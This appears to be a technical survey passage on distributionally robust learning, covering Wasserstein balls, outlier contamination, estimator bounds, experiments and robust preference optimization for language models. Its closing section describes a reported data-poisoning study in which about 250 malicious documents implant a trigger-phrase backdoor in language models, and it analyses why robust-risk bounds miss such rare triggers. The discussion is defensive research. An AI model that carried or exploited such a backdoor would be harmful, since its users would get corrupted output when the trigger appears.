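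Let $L$ be a bound on the slope of the losses as functions of the data. For a $W_1$ ball, the excess risk of the chosen model under $P_{\text{test}}$ is at most

$$L\,\max\{0,\;W_1(P,P_{\text{test}})-\rho\}+C(\rho)+R_n.$$

The first term is proportional to the distance from the ball to the target, so it falls as the radius grows and reaches zero when the ball contains the target. The second term is a penalty for caution, which rises with the radius. The remainder $R_n$ does not depend on the radius. It contains a sampling error, of order $1/\sqrt n$ if outcomes are bounded, and the gap between the best achievable losses under the two distributions, which more data does not reduce. For empirical risk minimization, the first term is the full $L\,W_1(P,P_{\text{test}})$ and there is no penalty. An example in the paper proves that empirical risk minimization cannot avoid this linear growth with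 the size of the shift.

The comparison is between upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not guarantee a smaller loss. The regression with $w_0=1$ and $\rho=0.1$ illustrates this. Every shift below moves the data by a $W_2$ distance of at most 0.1, so the target is always inside the ball:

| What happens at deployment | Loss of the true slope, 1 | Loss of the robust slope, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
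| Nothing | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| Random error in $x$ with standard deviation 0.1 | 1.010 | 1.018 |
| The instrument for $x$ reads 10% too high | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| The instrument for $x$ reads 10% too low | 1.010 | 1.036 |
| The error in $x$ is −0.1 times the noise in $y$ | 1.210 | 1.198 |

The robust slope is better in only two of the five cases. One is the worst case for the true slope, in which the errors in $x$ line up exactly with the noise in $y$. The other is an instrument that reads too high, which a learner who knew about it in advance could correct directly. The robust slope does worse under random measurement error, which is probably the most common of these faults.

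Li, Mao and colleagues ask what a learner gains from knowing the size or direction of the shift. They compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the learner sets an acceptable expected loss and picks the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. If the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO has the better bound, because the learner can set the radius equal to that size. If the learner knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, satisficing can do better. Their simulations with a newsvendor who stocks two products agree with these results.

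In another application, a network of warehouses faces higher demand than in the training data. Satisficing has the lower total cost when early orders are cheap and the learner badly underestimates the rise in demand. Its advantage shrinks as early orders become more expensive, and it reverses when the learner overestimates the rise.

### Small errors in the training data

The radius can also describe small errors in the training data themselves. The learner then wants to recover a parameter of the clean distribution, and the difficulty of doing so is measured by the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, calculate this error exactly for estimating a mean under $W_2$ shifts. Their motivating example is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, whose different imaging techniques alter every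 image slightly.

Suppose the clean points have a total variance of at most $d\sigma^2$ over their $d$ coordinates. If an adversary can shift the points in a coordinated way, with each point's distribution moving by at most $\rho$, the smallest possible worst-case mean squared error is

$$\Big(\rho+\sigma\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2.$$

If the adversary can only add the same vector to every point, the minimax error is $\rho^2+d\sigma^2/n$. The sample mean achieves the minimax error in both cases, for every $\rho$. For one-dimensional data with $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the two errors are 0.040 and 0.020 at 100 observations. At 10,000 they are 0.0121 and 0.0101, close to the floor of $\rho^2=0.01$.

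No estimator can get its error below the floor, because data with mean 0 shifted by 0.1 are indistinguishable from unshifted data with mean 0.1. The sample mean needs no correction, since a shift of average size $\rho$ cannot move it by more than $\rho$. The most damaging coordinated shift moves every point in the direction of the sample mean's existing error. Only an adversary who knows the true mean and has seen the whole sample can do this, so the larger of the two errors is a pessimistic estimate when the shift comes from a miscalibrated instrument.

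Least squares has the same property when the adversary shifts the labels of a regression with fixed features. Chao and Dobriban prove that it is exactly optimal for prediction error and within a factor of four of optimal for the squared error of the coefficients. Least squares does not shrink the coefficients, whereas training against a Wasserstein ball shrinks them even when the data are clean. The methods differ because the ball protects against errors in the features of future data, and shrinking the coefficients does not undo a shift in the training labels.

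The sample mean can lose its advantage when the learner knows the exact shape of the distribution. If the data are uniform over an interval of length 1, the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations has a mean squared error of 0.00019 at 50 observations, against 0.00167 for the sample mean. But the midpoint depends only on those two observations, so a small shift can make it very inaccurate. Chao and Dobriban recommend switching to the sample mean once $\rho$ exceeds roughly $1/n$. Their upper and lower bounds do not match for $\rho$ between about $n^{-1.5}$ and $n^{-0.5}$, so the best method in that range is unknown.

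*Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (Liu and Loh, 2021) studies $W_1$ shifts of mostly normal data and also estimates covariances. The estimator is a generative adversarial network, which adjusts the parameters of a simulated distribution until a second neural network, with limits on its weights, can no longer distinguish simulated from observed data. Comparing the distributions only through functions that such a network can compute avoids the $n^{-1/d}$ rate. For a fixed number of layers, the error bound has a sampling term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and a term proportional to $\rho$.

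To prove that this is often the best possible rate, Liu and Loh use the modulus of continuity, which is the largest difference between the parameters of two clean distributions within distance $\rho$ of each other. Either distribution could have produced the same data, so no estimator can guarantee an error much smaller than this difference. For normal distributions with the same covariance, the $W_1$ distance equals the distance between the means, so the modulus for the mean is $\rho$. The upper bound assumes that training finds the best network, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

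The median is more robust than the mean under Huber contamination but less robust under small Wasserstein shifts. A 5% share of bad points can move the sample mean without limit, but it moves the median of standard normal data by at most 0.066. A $W_2$ shift of 0.1 can move the median of the same data by 0.42, because the adversary only has to push the points between 0 and 0.42 up to 0.42. That shift moves the mean by at most 0.1.

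### Small errors and outliers together

When data contain both outliers and shifts that are small on average, the outliers make the sample mean fail, and outlier filters may not work either. A filter relies on the clean data having limited variance, and small average shifts can add a lot of variance. For example, moving 0.1% of the points by 100 is an average shift of only 0.1, but it adds about 10 to the variance.

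Nietert and colleagues found an efficient method in 2024 for clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction. It estimates the whole distribution, and the error depends on how many dimensions one looks at. For every projection onto $k$ dimensions, the $W_1$ error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{k\varepsilon}+\rho$$

plus a sampling term that shrinks as $n^{-1/\max(k,2)}$. Estimating a mean corresponds to $k=1$ and recovering the full distribution to $k=d$. For large samples no method can improve on the rate.

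The method also removes spread-out groups of bad points that the ordinary filter can miss, because it sums the excess variance over all directions. The error for a full distribution falls from $\sqrt d\,\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ to $\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around the repaired data then gives the excess-risk guarantee that previously required a combined set, and the sampling term depends on $k$ instead of $d$.

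In these results $\rho$ limits the average length of the shifts. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, consider a stronger adversary, who only has to keep the average movement along each direction below $\rho$. This adversary can add independent normal noise of standard deviation $\rho$ to every coordinate, because the average movement in any direction is then about $0.8\rho$. But each point moves about $\rho\sqrt d$ in total, which is $10\rho$ in 100 dimensions. Applying the earlier guarantee to this adversary would therefore multiply the $\rho$ term by $\sqrt d$.

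Pittas and Pensia prove that for estimating a mean the extra factor is unnecessary. The error is at most a constant times $\rho$ plus a sampling term of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ plus an outlier term, which depends on the tails of the clean data:

| Clean data | Outlier term | At $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.09 |
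| Bounded fourth moments, variance 1 in every direction | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.11 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.22 |

These rates are optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and existing filters achieve them with one changed setting. Shifts that are small on average can inflate the variance of the good points, but only if a few points move very far. Treating those few as additional outliers leaves a large set of points that satisfies the filter's assumptions. This result disproves Nietert and colleagues' suspicion that no fast algorithm could reach the sub-Gaussian rate when both corruptions are present.

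The stronger adversary does increase the error in recovering a whole distribution. If the learner sees normal data with standard deviation $\rho\le1$ in each coordinate, the adversary might have changed nothing, or all the clean data might have been at the origin before the adversary added noise. The $W_1$ distance between these two clean distributions is about $\rho\sqrt d$. No method can tell which is the true one, so every method has an error of at least half that distance in one of the two cases.

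### Protection from outliers when there are none

Protection from outliers also has a price when the data are clean. Statisticians measure it by efficiency, the ratio of the sample mean's variance to the other estimator's variance. On clean normal data, the median has an efficiency of $2/\pi$, or 64%, so it needs 157 observations to be as accurate as the mean of 100. Less drastic estimators are much cheaper:

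| Estimator | Efficiency on clean normal data | Observations that match 100 for the mean | Largest error from 5% Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 100 | Unlimited |
| Huber's estimator, cutoff at 1.345 standard deviations | 95% | 105 | 0.086 |
| Mean after dropping the lowest and highest 10% | 94% | 106 | 0.089 |
| Median | 64% | 157 | 0.066 |

The last column is for unlimited standard normal data, with the bad points placed where they do the most harm. Giving up about 5% of the sample is a small loss for reducing an unlimited error to below 0.1. The median gives up far more of the sample and reduces the largest error by only another 0.02.

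Lower efficiency makes the estimate noisier, which a larger sample can offset, whereas the bias from a fixed radius remains. A worst-case method with an outlier allowance can also avoid lasting bias. If the adversary can delete 5% of the points in the regression above, with clean normal data and $\rho=0$, the learner minimizes the average of the largest 95% of squared errors. All the errors grow in proportion when the slope is wrong, so the learner still picks the true slope. The only visible effect is that the reported loss rises from 1 to 1.05.

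### Choosing ρ, ε and the limit on spread

A learner facing both kinds of corruption has to choose values for $\rho$, $\varepsilon$ and the limit on the clean data's spread. Knowing $\rho$ and either of the other two is enough to match the error bounds of Nietert and colleagues up to constant factors, and an appendix to their 2023 paper shows that knowing less is not enough. Upper bounds on all three also give a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on those bounds, which may be far too high.

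The proof that $\rho$ is indispensable uses a loss of $z/\theta+\theta$, where $\theta$ is positive and every observation is at $z=0$. If the true value of $z$ is $\rho$, the best choice is $\theta=\sqrt\rho$, with a loss of $2\sqrt\rho$. A learner who picks $\theta=1$ when the true value is 100 has a loss of 101, compared with a best possible loss of 20. One who picks $\theta=10$ to be safe when the true value is 0.01 has a loss of about 10, compared with a best possible 0.2. The observations are the same in both cases, so the data cannot determine which $\theta$ to choose. This is an extreme construction. In a simple linear regression in the same paper, halving or doubling $\rho$ made little difference to the excess risk.

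A learner that knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor the spread cannot tell outliers from rare but genuine values. In the running example, a learner that knows $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 can find the spread by trying limits of 1, 2, 4 and so on until some permitted deletion brings the standard deviation within the limit. The search stops at 1, because deleting all the outliers leaves a standard deviation of 1.

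A slightly wrong $\varepsilon$ can make this search choose the wrong limit. If the learner allows for only 4% contamination, at least 1% of the remaining mass is at 100, and the root mean square of the data is at least 10.3. The search then stops at a limit of 16, and the learner picks an estimate of about 2.5 instead of 0. A sudden jump in the required spread is at least a warning that $\varepsilon$ may be too small.

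Most practitioners avoid these questions by using cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data for each candidate setting and keeps the setting with the smallest loss on the rest. This fails with contaminated data because the held-out points contain the same kind of outliers. In the running example, the average squared loss on held-out data is 501 for the correct estimate of 0 and 476 for the contaminated mean of 5, so cross-validation selects the wrong estimate, and more data makes this more certain.

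The problem is worse in the earlier regression, where the true slope is 1 and 5% of the points are at $x=10$, $y=-100$. Least squares gives a slope of −8.2 and a validation loss of 97. The ball of radius 22.3 gives a slope of −0.1 and a validation loss of about 491, although its true excess risk is 1.2, compared with 85 for least squares. Cross-validation would therefore set the radius to zero and remove the protection.

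Comparing settings by their median validation loss avoids this problem, but it ignores almost half of the cases, including any minority on which the model performs badly. Dropping only the largest 5% of validation losses discards less data, but it again requires knowing $\varepsilon$, and it keeps outliers whose losses are not unusually large.

A small set of carefully checked data is a better solution when someone can collect it. In the running example, one clean point is enough to choose between estimates of 0 and 5, since its squared loss is 1 for the first and at least 16 for the second. But the learner needs about 1,600 clean points to tell an estimate of 0 from one of 0.1 with reasonable confidence.

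*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tracks three radii as the sample grows: the one that cross-validation selects, the one with the smallest test loss, and the smallest one whose reported loss is a valid upper bound in at least 95% of trials. Even with perfectly clean validation data, cross-validation is designed to find only the second. It also cannot prepare the model for a later shift, because the held-out points come from the same distribution as the training data. In the regression with a true slope of $w_0$ and unlimited clean data, it would choose a radius of zero regardless of any shift at deployment.

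## What experiments comparing the methods show

In almost every comparison so far, the method proposed in the paper performs best. The design of a test therefore matters more than its ranking, starting with whether the contamination is in the training data or the test data. Some studies corrupt the training data and measure the loss on clean data, which favors methods that correct for corruption. Others train on clean data and put unusual cases in the test set, which favors methods that prepare for rare events.

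### Regression with planted outliers

Later experiments followed the design that Nietert and colleagues used in 2023. In their main test, the clean labels are an exact linear function of standard normal features, the true weight vector has length 1, and the loss is the absolute error. They pick a random 10% of the points, multiply their features by 8 and their labels by −64, and then add 0.1 to every label. Apart from this small shift, the outliers fit a linear model whose weights are −8 times the true ones, so a learner that fits them gets the sign of every weight wrong.

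With 10 to 100 observations, the combined set kept the excess risk low as long as its $\varepsilon$ was at least the true value of 0.1. Setting it to 0.2 also worked, so allowing for too many outliers was safe in this test. Nietert and colleagues chose the corruption so that the excess risk of an ordinary Wasserstein ball grows without limit as the corruption factor, here 8, increases. They also measured excess risk on the clean version of the training sample, so their results leave out the error from having few observations.

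Wang, Shen and colleagues ran almost the same test in 2024 with more data and added their unbalanced-transport method, which charges the adversary for reweighting the data instead of fixing a share to discard. With ten dimensions and averages over ten runs, they report these excess risks and running times:

| Observations | Ordinary ball | Combined set | Unbalanced transport | Seconds, combined set | Seconds, unbalanced transport |
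|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.230 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2.298 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.441 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.352 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 1,439 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 0.380 | not finished | 0.031 | over 12,000 | 22 |

If the true weights again have length 1, a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 0.80. With 80 observations, the ordinary ball's excess risk is four times as high. Both robust methods do far better, and by 10,000 observations they differ only in speed.

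The ordinary ball improves a great deal with more data because a larger sample makes the outliers less likely to outweigh the good points. Under absolute loss, a point's influence on the weights is proportional to the size of its features. The outliers are 10% of the points and have features 8 times as large, so their total influence is 0.8, against 0.9 for the good points. With unlimited data the good points slightly outweigh the outliers, but in a sample of 80 the reverse can happen by chance. When Wang, Shen and colleagues varied how many times larger the outliers' features were, the ordinary ball's excess risk was 0.14 at a factor of 4, 2.8 at 8 and 6.4 at 12. At 12 the outliers' total influence is 1.2, so more data would not help. The combined set's excess risk stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 throughout, and that of unbalanced transport stayed at about 0.06.

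Unbalanced transport subtracts from the loss a multiple of each point's distance to an estimated centre, and it works well only when that multiple is large enough. With a multiple of 2 or more, the excess risk was about 0.06. With a multiple of 1, it was 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the transport penalty. Without the term, it was about 5, worse than the ordinary ball's 3.0, because the set still contains distributions with even worse outliers and the adversary chooses those.

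In this test the adversary also moves no points, at least near the true weights. Wang, Shen and colleagues show that, at their settings, the penalty for moving a point exceeds the adversary's gain, so the method reduces to reweighting. The good result is therefore evidence for the weights but not for the protection against small shifts.

These outliers are also easy to find. With ten features, their root mean square distance from the centre is about 69, compared with 3.3 for the good points. A learner could probably discard nearly all of them with a simple distance rule and then fit an ordinary model, but neither study includes this baseline. The results support the combined set and unbalanced transport over a single ball, but they don't show whether either is better than cleaning the data first.

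### Outliers at a moderate distance

Classification gives a less one-sided picture. In another test by Wang, Shen and colleagues, the label is the sign of a linear function of ten features. For 10% of the 100 points, they multiply the features by a negative number and keep the label, which puts these points on the wrong side of the boundary. The accuracies depend on how far out the points land:

| Features of the bad points multiplied by | Ordinary ball | Combined set | Unbalanced transport |
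|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 73% | 72% | 92% |
| −10 | 66% | 79% | 93% |
| −30 | 68% | 90% | 96% |
| −100 | 56% | 97% | 95% |

At −6 the combined set is no better than the ordinary ball, but at −100 it is the best of the three. The earlier calculation for the mean had the same pattern, because a limit on spread excludes only points that are far out. Nietert and colleagues used −100, the most favourable of these values for their method, in their own classification test. The gap between the two sets was still smaller than in regression, because this corruption cannot make the ordinary ball's excess risk infinite.

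In this task, the ordinary ball's accuracy fell as data increased, from 65% with 80 observations to 30% with 10,000, which is worse than guessing. Over the same range, the combined set's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and unbalanced transport's rose from 96% to 98%. But the combined set's excess risk fell only from 0.61 to 0.54. The hinge loss also penalizes correct predictions that are too close to the boundary, so a model can classify points correctly and still have a high loss.

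Wang, Shen and colleagues fixed the settings of their method in advance. Accuracy at a factor of −10 ranged from 47% to 95% across a grid of transport penalties from 1 to 80 and reweighting penalties from 0.1 to 100. It was at least 90% over a large part of the grid, so the method isn't fragile, but someone with only contaminated data can't reliably tell which settings work well. A wrong guess about $\varepsilon$ mattered less. When the learner assumed 5%, 10% or 20% contamination, the combined set's accuracy was 81%, 85% and 86%, while unbalanced transport stayed at 93%.

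### Robust averages and filtered samples

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested a different kind of uncertainty set, defined through the losses, on regression with outliers. A distribution belongs to the set if its mean square is below a limit and, for every model the learner could choose, its expected loss is at most a fixed margin above an estimate from the data. The margin only has to cover errors in the estimated losses, so it can shrink at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension.

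The worst-case loss over this set is at most the estimated loss plus the margin. If the estimate is a plain average over contaminated data, outliers affect the objective again, so the method needs a robust estimate. Fang and colleagues report that their method performs well on new data compared with existing approaches.

A common robust estimate, median-of-means, splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. It works if more than half of the blocks contain no outlier. In the running example, where 5% of the points are at 100, blocks of five points give an estimate of 0.2 for the mean and blocks of ten give 0.4. With blocks of 14, more than half contain an outlier, and the estimate rises to 6.6. With blocks of one point, the method is the ordinary median, and the estimate is +1. Choosing a suitable block size therefore requires a rough idea of the contamination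 fraction $\varepsilon$ for this method also.

*Wasserstein Filtering* cleans the sample before any model is fitted. It keeps the $1-\varepsilon$ share of the points whose distribution is farthest in $W_1$ from that of the whole sample. This tends to remove outliers, because removing a point changes the distribution most when it is far from the others. In the running example, removing the points at 100 leaves a distribution 5.00 away from the observed one, while removing the same number of points at +1 leaves one only 0.31 away. An exact search over subsets is NP-hard, so the paper relaxes the problem to one with continuous weights and drops the points with the lowest weights. A simpler version scores each point by the effect of removing it alone, but this misses outliers that come in clusters, because removing one leaves its neighbours in place.

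The paper reports competitive outlier detection on synthetic data and standard anomaly benchmarks. For heavily contaminated training data, it also reports better samples from diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. These results support cleaning the data first, particularly since the same filtered data can be used for any later model. The optimality proof assumes that bad points are either well separated from the good data or locally indistinguishable from them. Outliers at a moderate distance fit neither case and are harder to handle. The filter would also remove a genuine group of points far from the rest, such as 5% of customers who spent 100 times as much as the others.

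### Unusual cases at deployment

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* provides the strongest evidence for mixing the observed distribution with a bad one, but all of that evidence concerns contamination at deployment. The training data are clean, which in the paper means that they come from the distribution the learner wants to start from.

The first test is a newsvendor problem with five products. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. Training demand has heavy tails, and 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases come from a separate distribution of demand spikes. For a single product with no contamination, the cheapest policy is to order enough to meet demand in $8/(8+3)=73\%$ of cases. If 10% of cases are spikes larger than any sensible order, the best order covers 81% of ordinary cases, and with 20% spikes it covers 91%. A method that raises orders therefore has an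 advantage, and adding the largest loss in a region to the objective can raise them.

The paper compares the mixture set with three KL methods and the combined set of Nietert and colleagues. With 10% or 20% spikes, the mixture set had the best trade-off between the mean and the variance of the cost. With no spikes, its best result was close to those of the other methods, but a large $\varepsilon$ made its solutions too conservative. The mixture set took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 for the KL methods and 23.5 for the combined set.

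This is a hard test for the combined set, because the training data contain no planted outliers and so its allowance for deleting them doesn't help. The comparison also reports the test cost for a range of values of $\varepsilon$. A shopkeeper has to choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing the spikes, so the best result in that range is an optimistic estimate of the benefit.

The second test uses real data on California house prices. The learner trains on the eastern half of the data and predicts prices in the western 20%, with a gap in between so that neighbouring districts do not fall on both sides. This shift changes the mix of coastal and inland houses. All methods fit linear models, and the four distributionally robust or plain learners below use absolute loss, apart from ridge regression, which uses the standard squared loss with a penalty on large weights:

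| Method | Mean absolute error | Average error in the worst 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture set | $107,000 | $239,000 |
| Wasserstein ball | $123,000 | $265,000 |
| Plain averaging | $127,000 | $277,000 |
| CVaR | $130,000 | $272,000 |
| Ridge regression | $132,000 | $277,000 |

The paper chose the settings by cross-validation on blocks of land within the eastern region, so it did not tune on the test data. The mixture set's mean error is 13% lower than the Wasserstein ball's, a substantial gain. But the mixture set's nominal distribution is a Gaussian copula, a smooth model fitted to the data, so part of the gain may come from the smoothing and not from the bad component. We also cannot learn much about other regions from the 100 repetitions. Plain averaging gave the same results in every repetition, which suggests that the repetitions mainly measure the randomness in the mixture method's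 sampling.

The third test separates the parts more clearly. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. The paper divides the test comments into 16 groups by the identity they mention and their label, and reports the accuracy on the worst group. All methods use the same fixed word features and a linear classifier:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
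|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Worst mixture of groups | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Worst mixture of groups, filtered data | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Worst mixture of groups plus a bad component | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Guarding against changes in the groups' proportions raises worst-group accuracy by 43 percentage points over plain averaging. Adding the bad component raises it by another 6 points and recovers almost 6 points of mean accuracy. Filtering the data to the region where the bad component may lie made no difference on its own, so it does not explain the gain. Even with both protections, worst-group accuracy is 51.6%, barely better than guessing. The result favours adding a bad component to a set that already describes the expected shift, though most of the benefit comes from describing the shift.

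### Mixtures in finance

Two 2026 studies apply mixture sets to investment, but neither compares, on equal terms, mixing in a bad distribution with using a Wasserstein ball. The numerical examples in *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* use new data to compare portfolios from its mixture of normal markets and crises with portfolios from plain averaging. This comparison can show that some robustness helps, but it does not test the paper's argument that a single ball would be too cautious.

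*Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2026) compares the three sets directly, using data from the Canada Pension Plan. The fund must choose investments and contribution rates so that its assets cover the present value of the pensions it owes. The Wasserstein and box sets gave better funding ratios and returns than the mixture set or a conventional model with fixed scenario probabilities.

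Ghahtarani and colleagues use "mixture" in a different sense from Huber contamination. Their mixture set contains weighted averages of several candidate distributions over the same scenarios, with no arbitrary component. If one candidate gives a crisis a probability of 5% and another gives it 10%, no average of the two can exceed 10%. A box set puts an interval around each scenario's probability, so it can allow 15% if the fund chooses a wide enough interval. The study therefore suggests that a short list of candidates may be too narrow, but it has little bearing on Huber contamination.

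### Mislabelled and shifted preferences

The same disagreement about optimism and pessimism also arises in training language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. Let $m$ be a constant times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and how much it has raised that of the other. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. If someone recorded the preference backwards, a good model has a negative $m$ on that pair and therefore a large loss.

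Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average loss by

$$-\tau\log\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(m_i)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the method reweights the pairs. Although the paper presents this as distributionally robust, it is the optimistic kind of reweighting, since it lowers the weight of pairs with large losses. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the data. They take the worst case over a Wasserstein or KL ball, and the KL version raises the weight of pairs with large losses.

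The difference is large even for moderate margins, such as −3 for one pair and +3 for another. In ordinary DPO, the first pair has 20 times as much weight in the gradient as the second. With $\tau=1$, the optimistic objective gives them equal weight, while a KL worst case gives the first about 400 times as much. Weighting the first pair that heavily is a serious mistake if it is a labelling error. But if it comes from a minority of users with different tastes, the optimistic objective discounts real preferences.

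Wu and colleagues report an improvement over ordinary DPO with noisy labels, and Xu and colleagues report one with shifted preferences, each in the setting their method was designed for. These results are consistent with each other and with the argument that errors in the training data and changes at deployment call for different treatment. A data set with both problems is harder to handle, because a large loss alone is not enough to distinguish an error from a minority preference.

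### A constant number of poisoned documents

All the methods so far describe gross errors by their share of the data, but that share is a poor guide to one kind of attack. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents could implant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

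The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet a similar number of poisoned documents was enough to harm either model. These made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so $\varepsilon$ was about $1.6\times10^{-6}$. If the fraction of poisoned text determined the harm, an attacker would have needed many more documents for the larger data set.

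This does not contradict the theorems about small $\varepsilon$, because they bound an average. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, and a learner guarantees only that the average loss is at most $b$. On a group of inputs that makes up a share $q$ of the true distribution, the average loss can then be as high as $b/q$, or 1 if that is smaller. With $b=0.001$, the average loss is at most 0.01 on a group that makes up 10% of inputs, but it can be as high as 1 on inputs with a trigger that appears in one input per million. If the trigger never occurs in the true distribution, a model with a backdoor can have zero excess risk.

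The attacker decides how often the trigger appears at deployment, so the learner's uncertainty set needs to include inputs with the trigger. A bad component restricted to a region that holds most of the data may well exclude these inputs, because the trigger phrase is rare by design. A wider region would include them, but the learner would still need to know the right response, and the only training examples with the trigger may be the poisoned ones.

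One advantage of a Wasserstein ball here is that it can include triggered inputs with the right responses if distance counts the number of words changed. Inserting a short phrase into a clean document is then a small change, and the correct continuation can stay the same. To benefit, the learner has to find the phrase among a vast number of possible insertions, and a training method that searches only for the most damaging small changes it can find may miss it.
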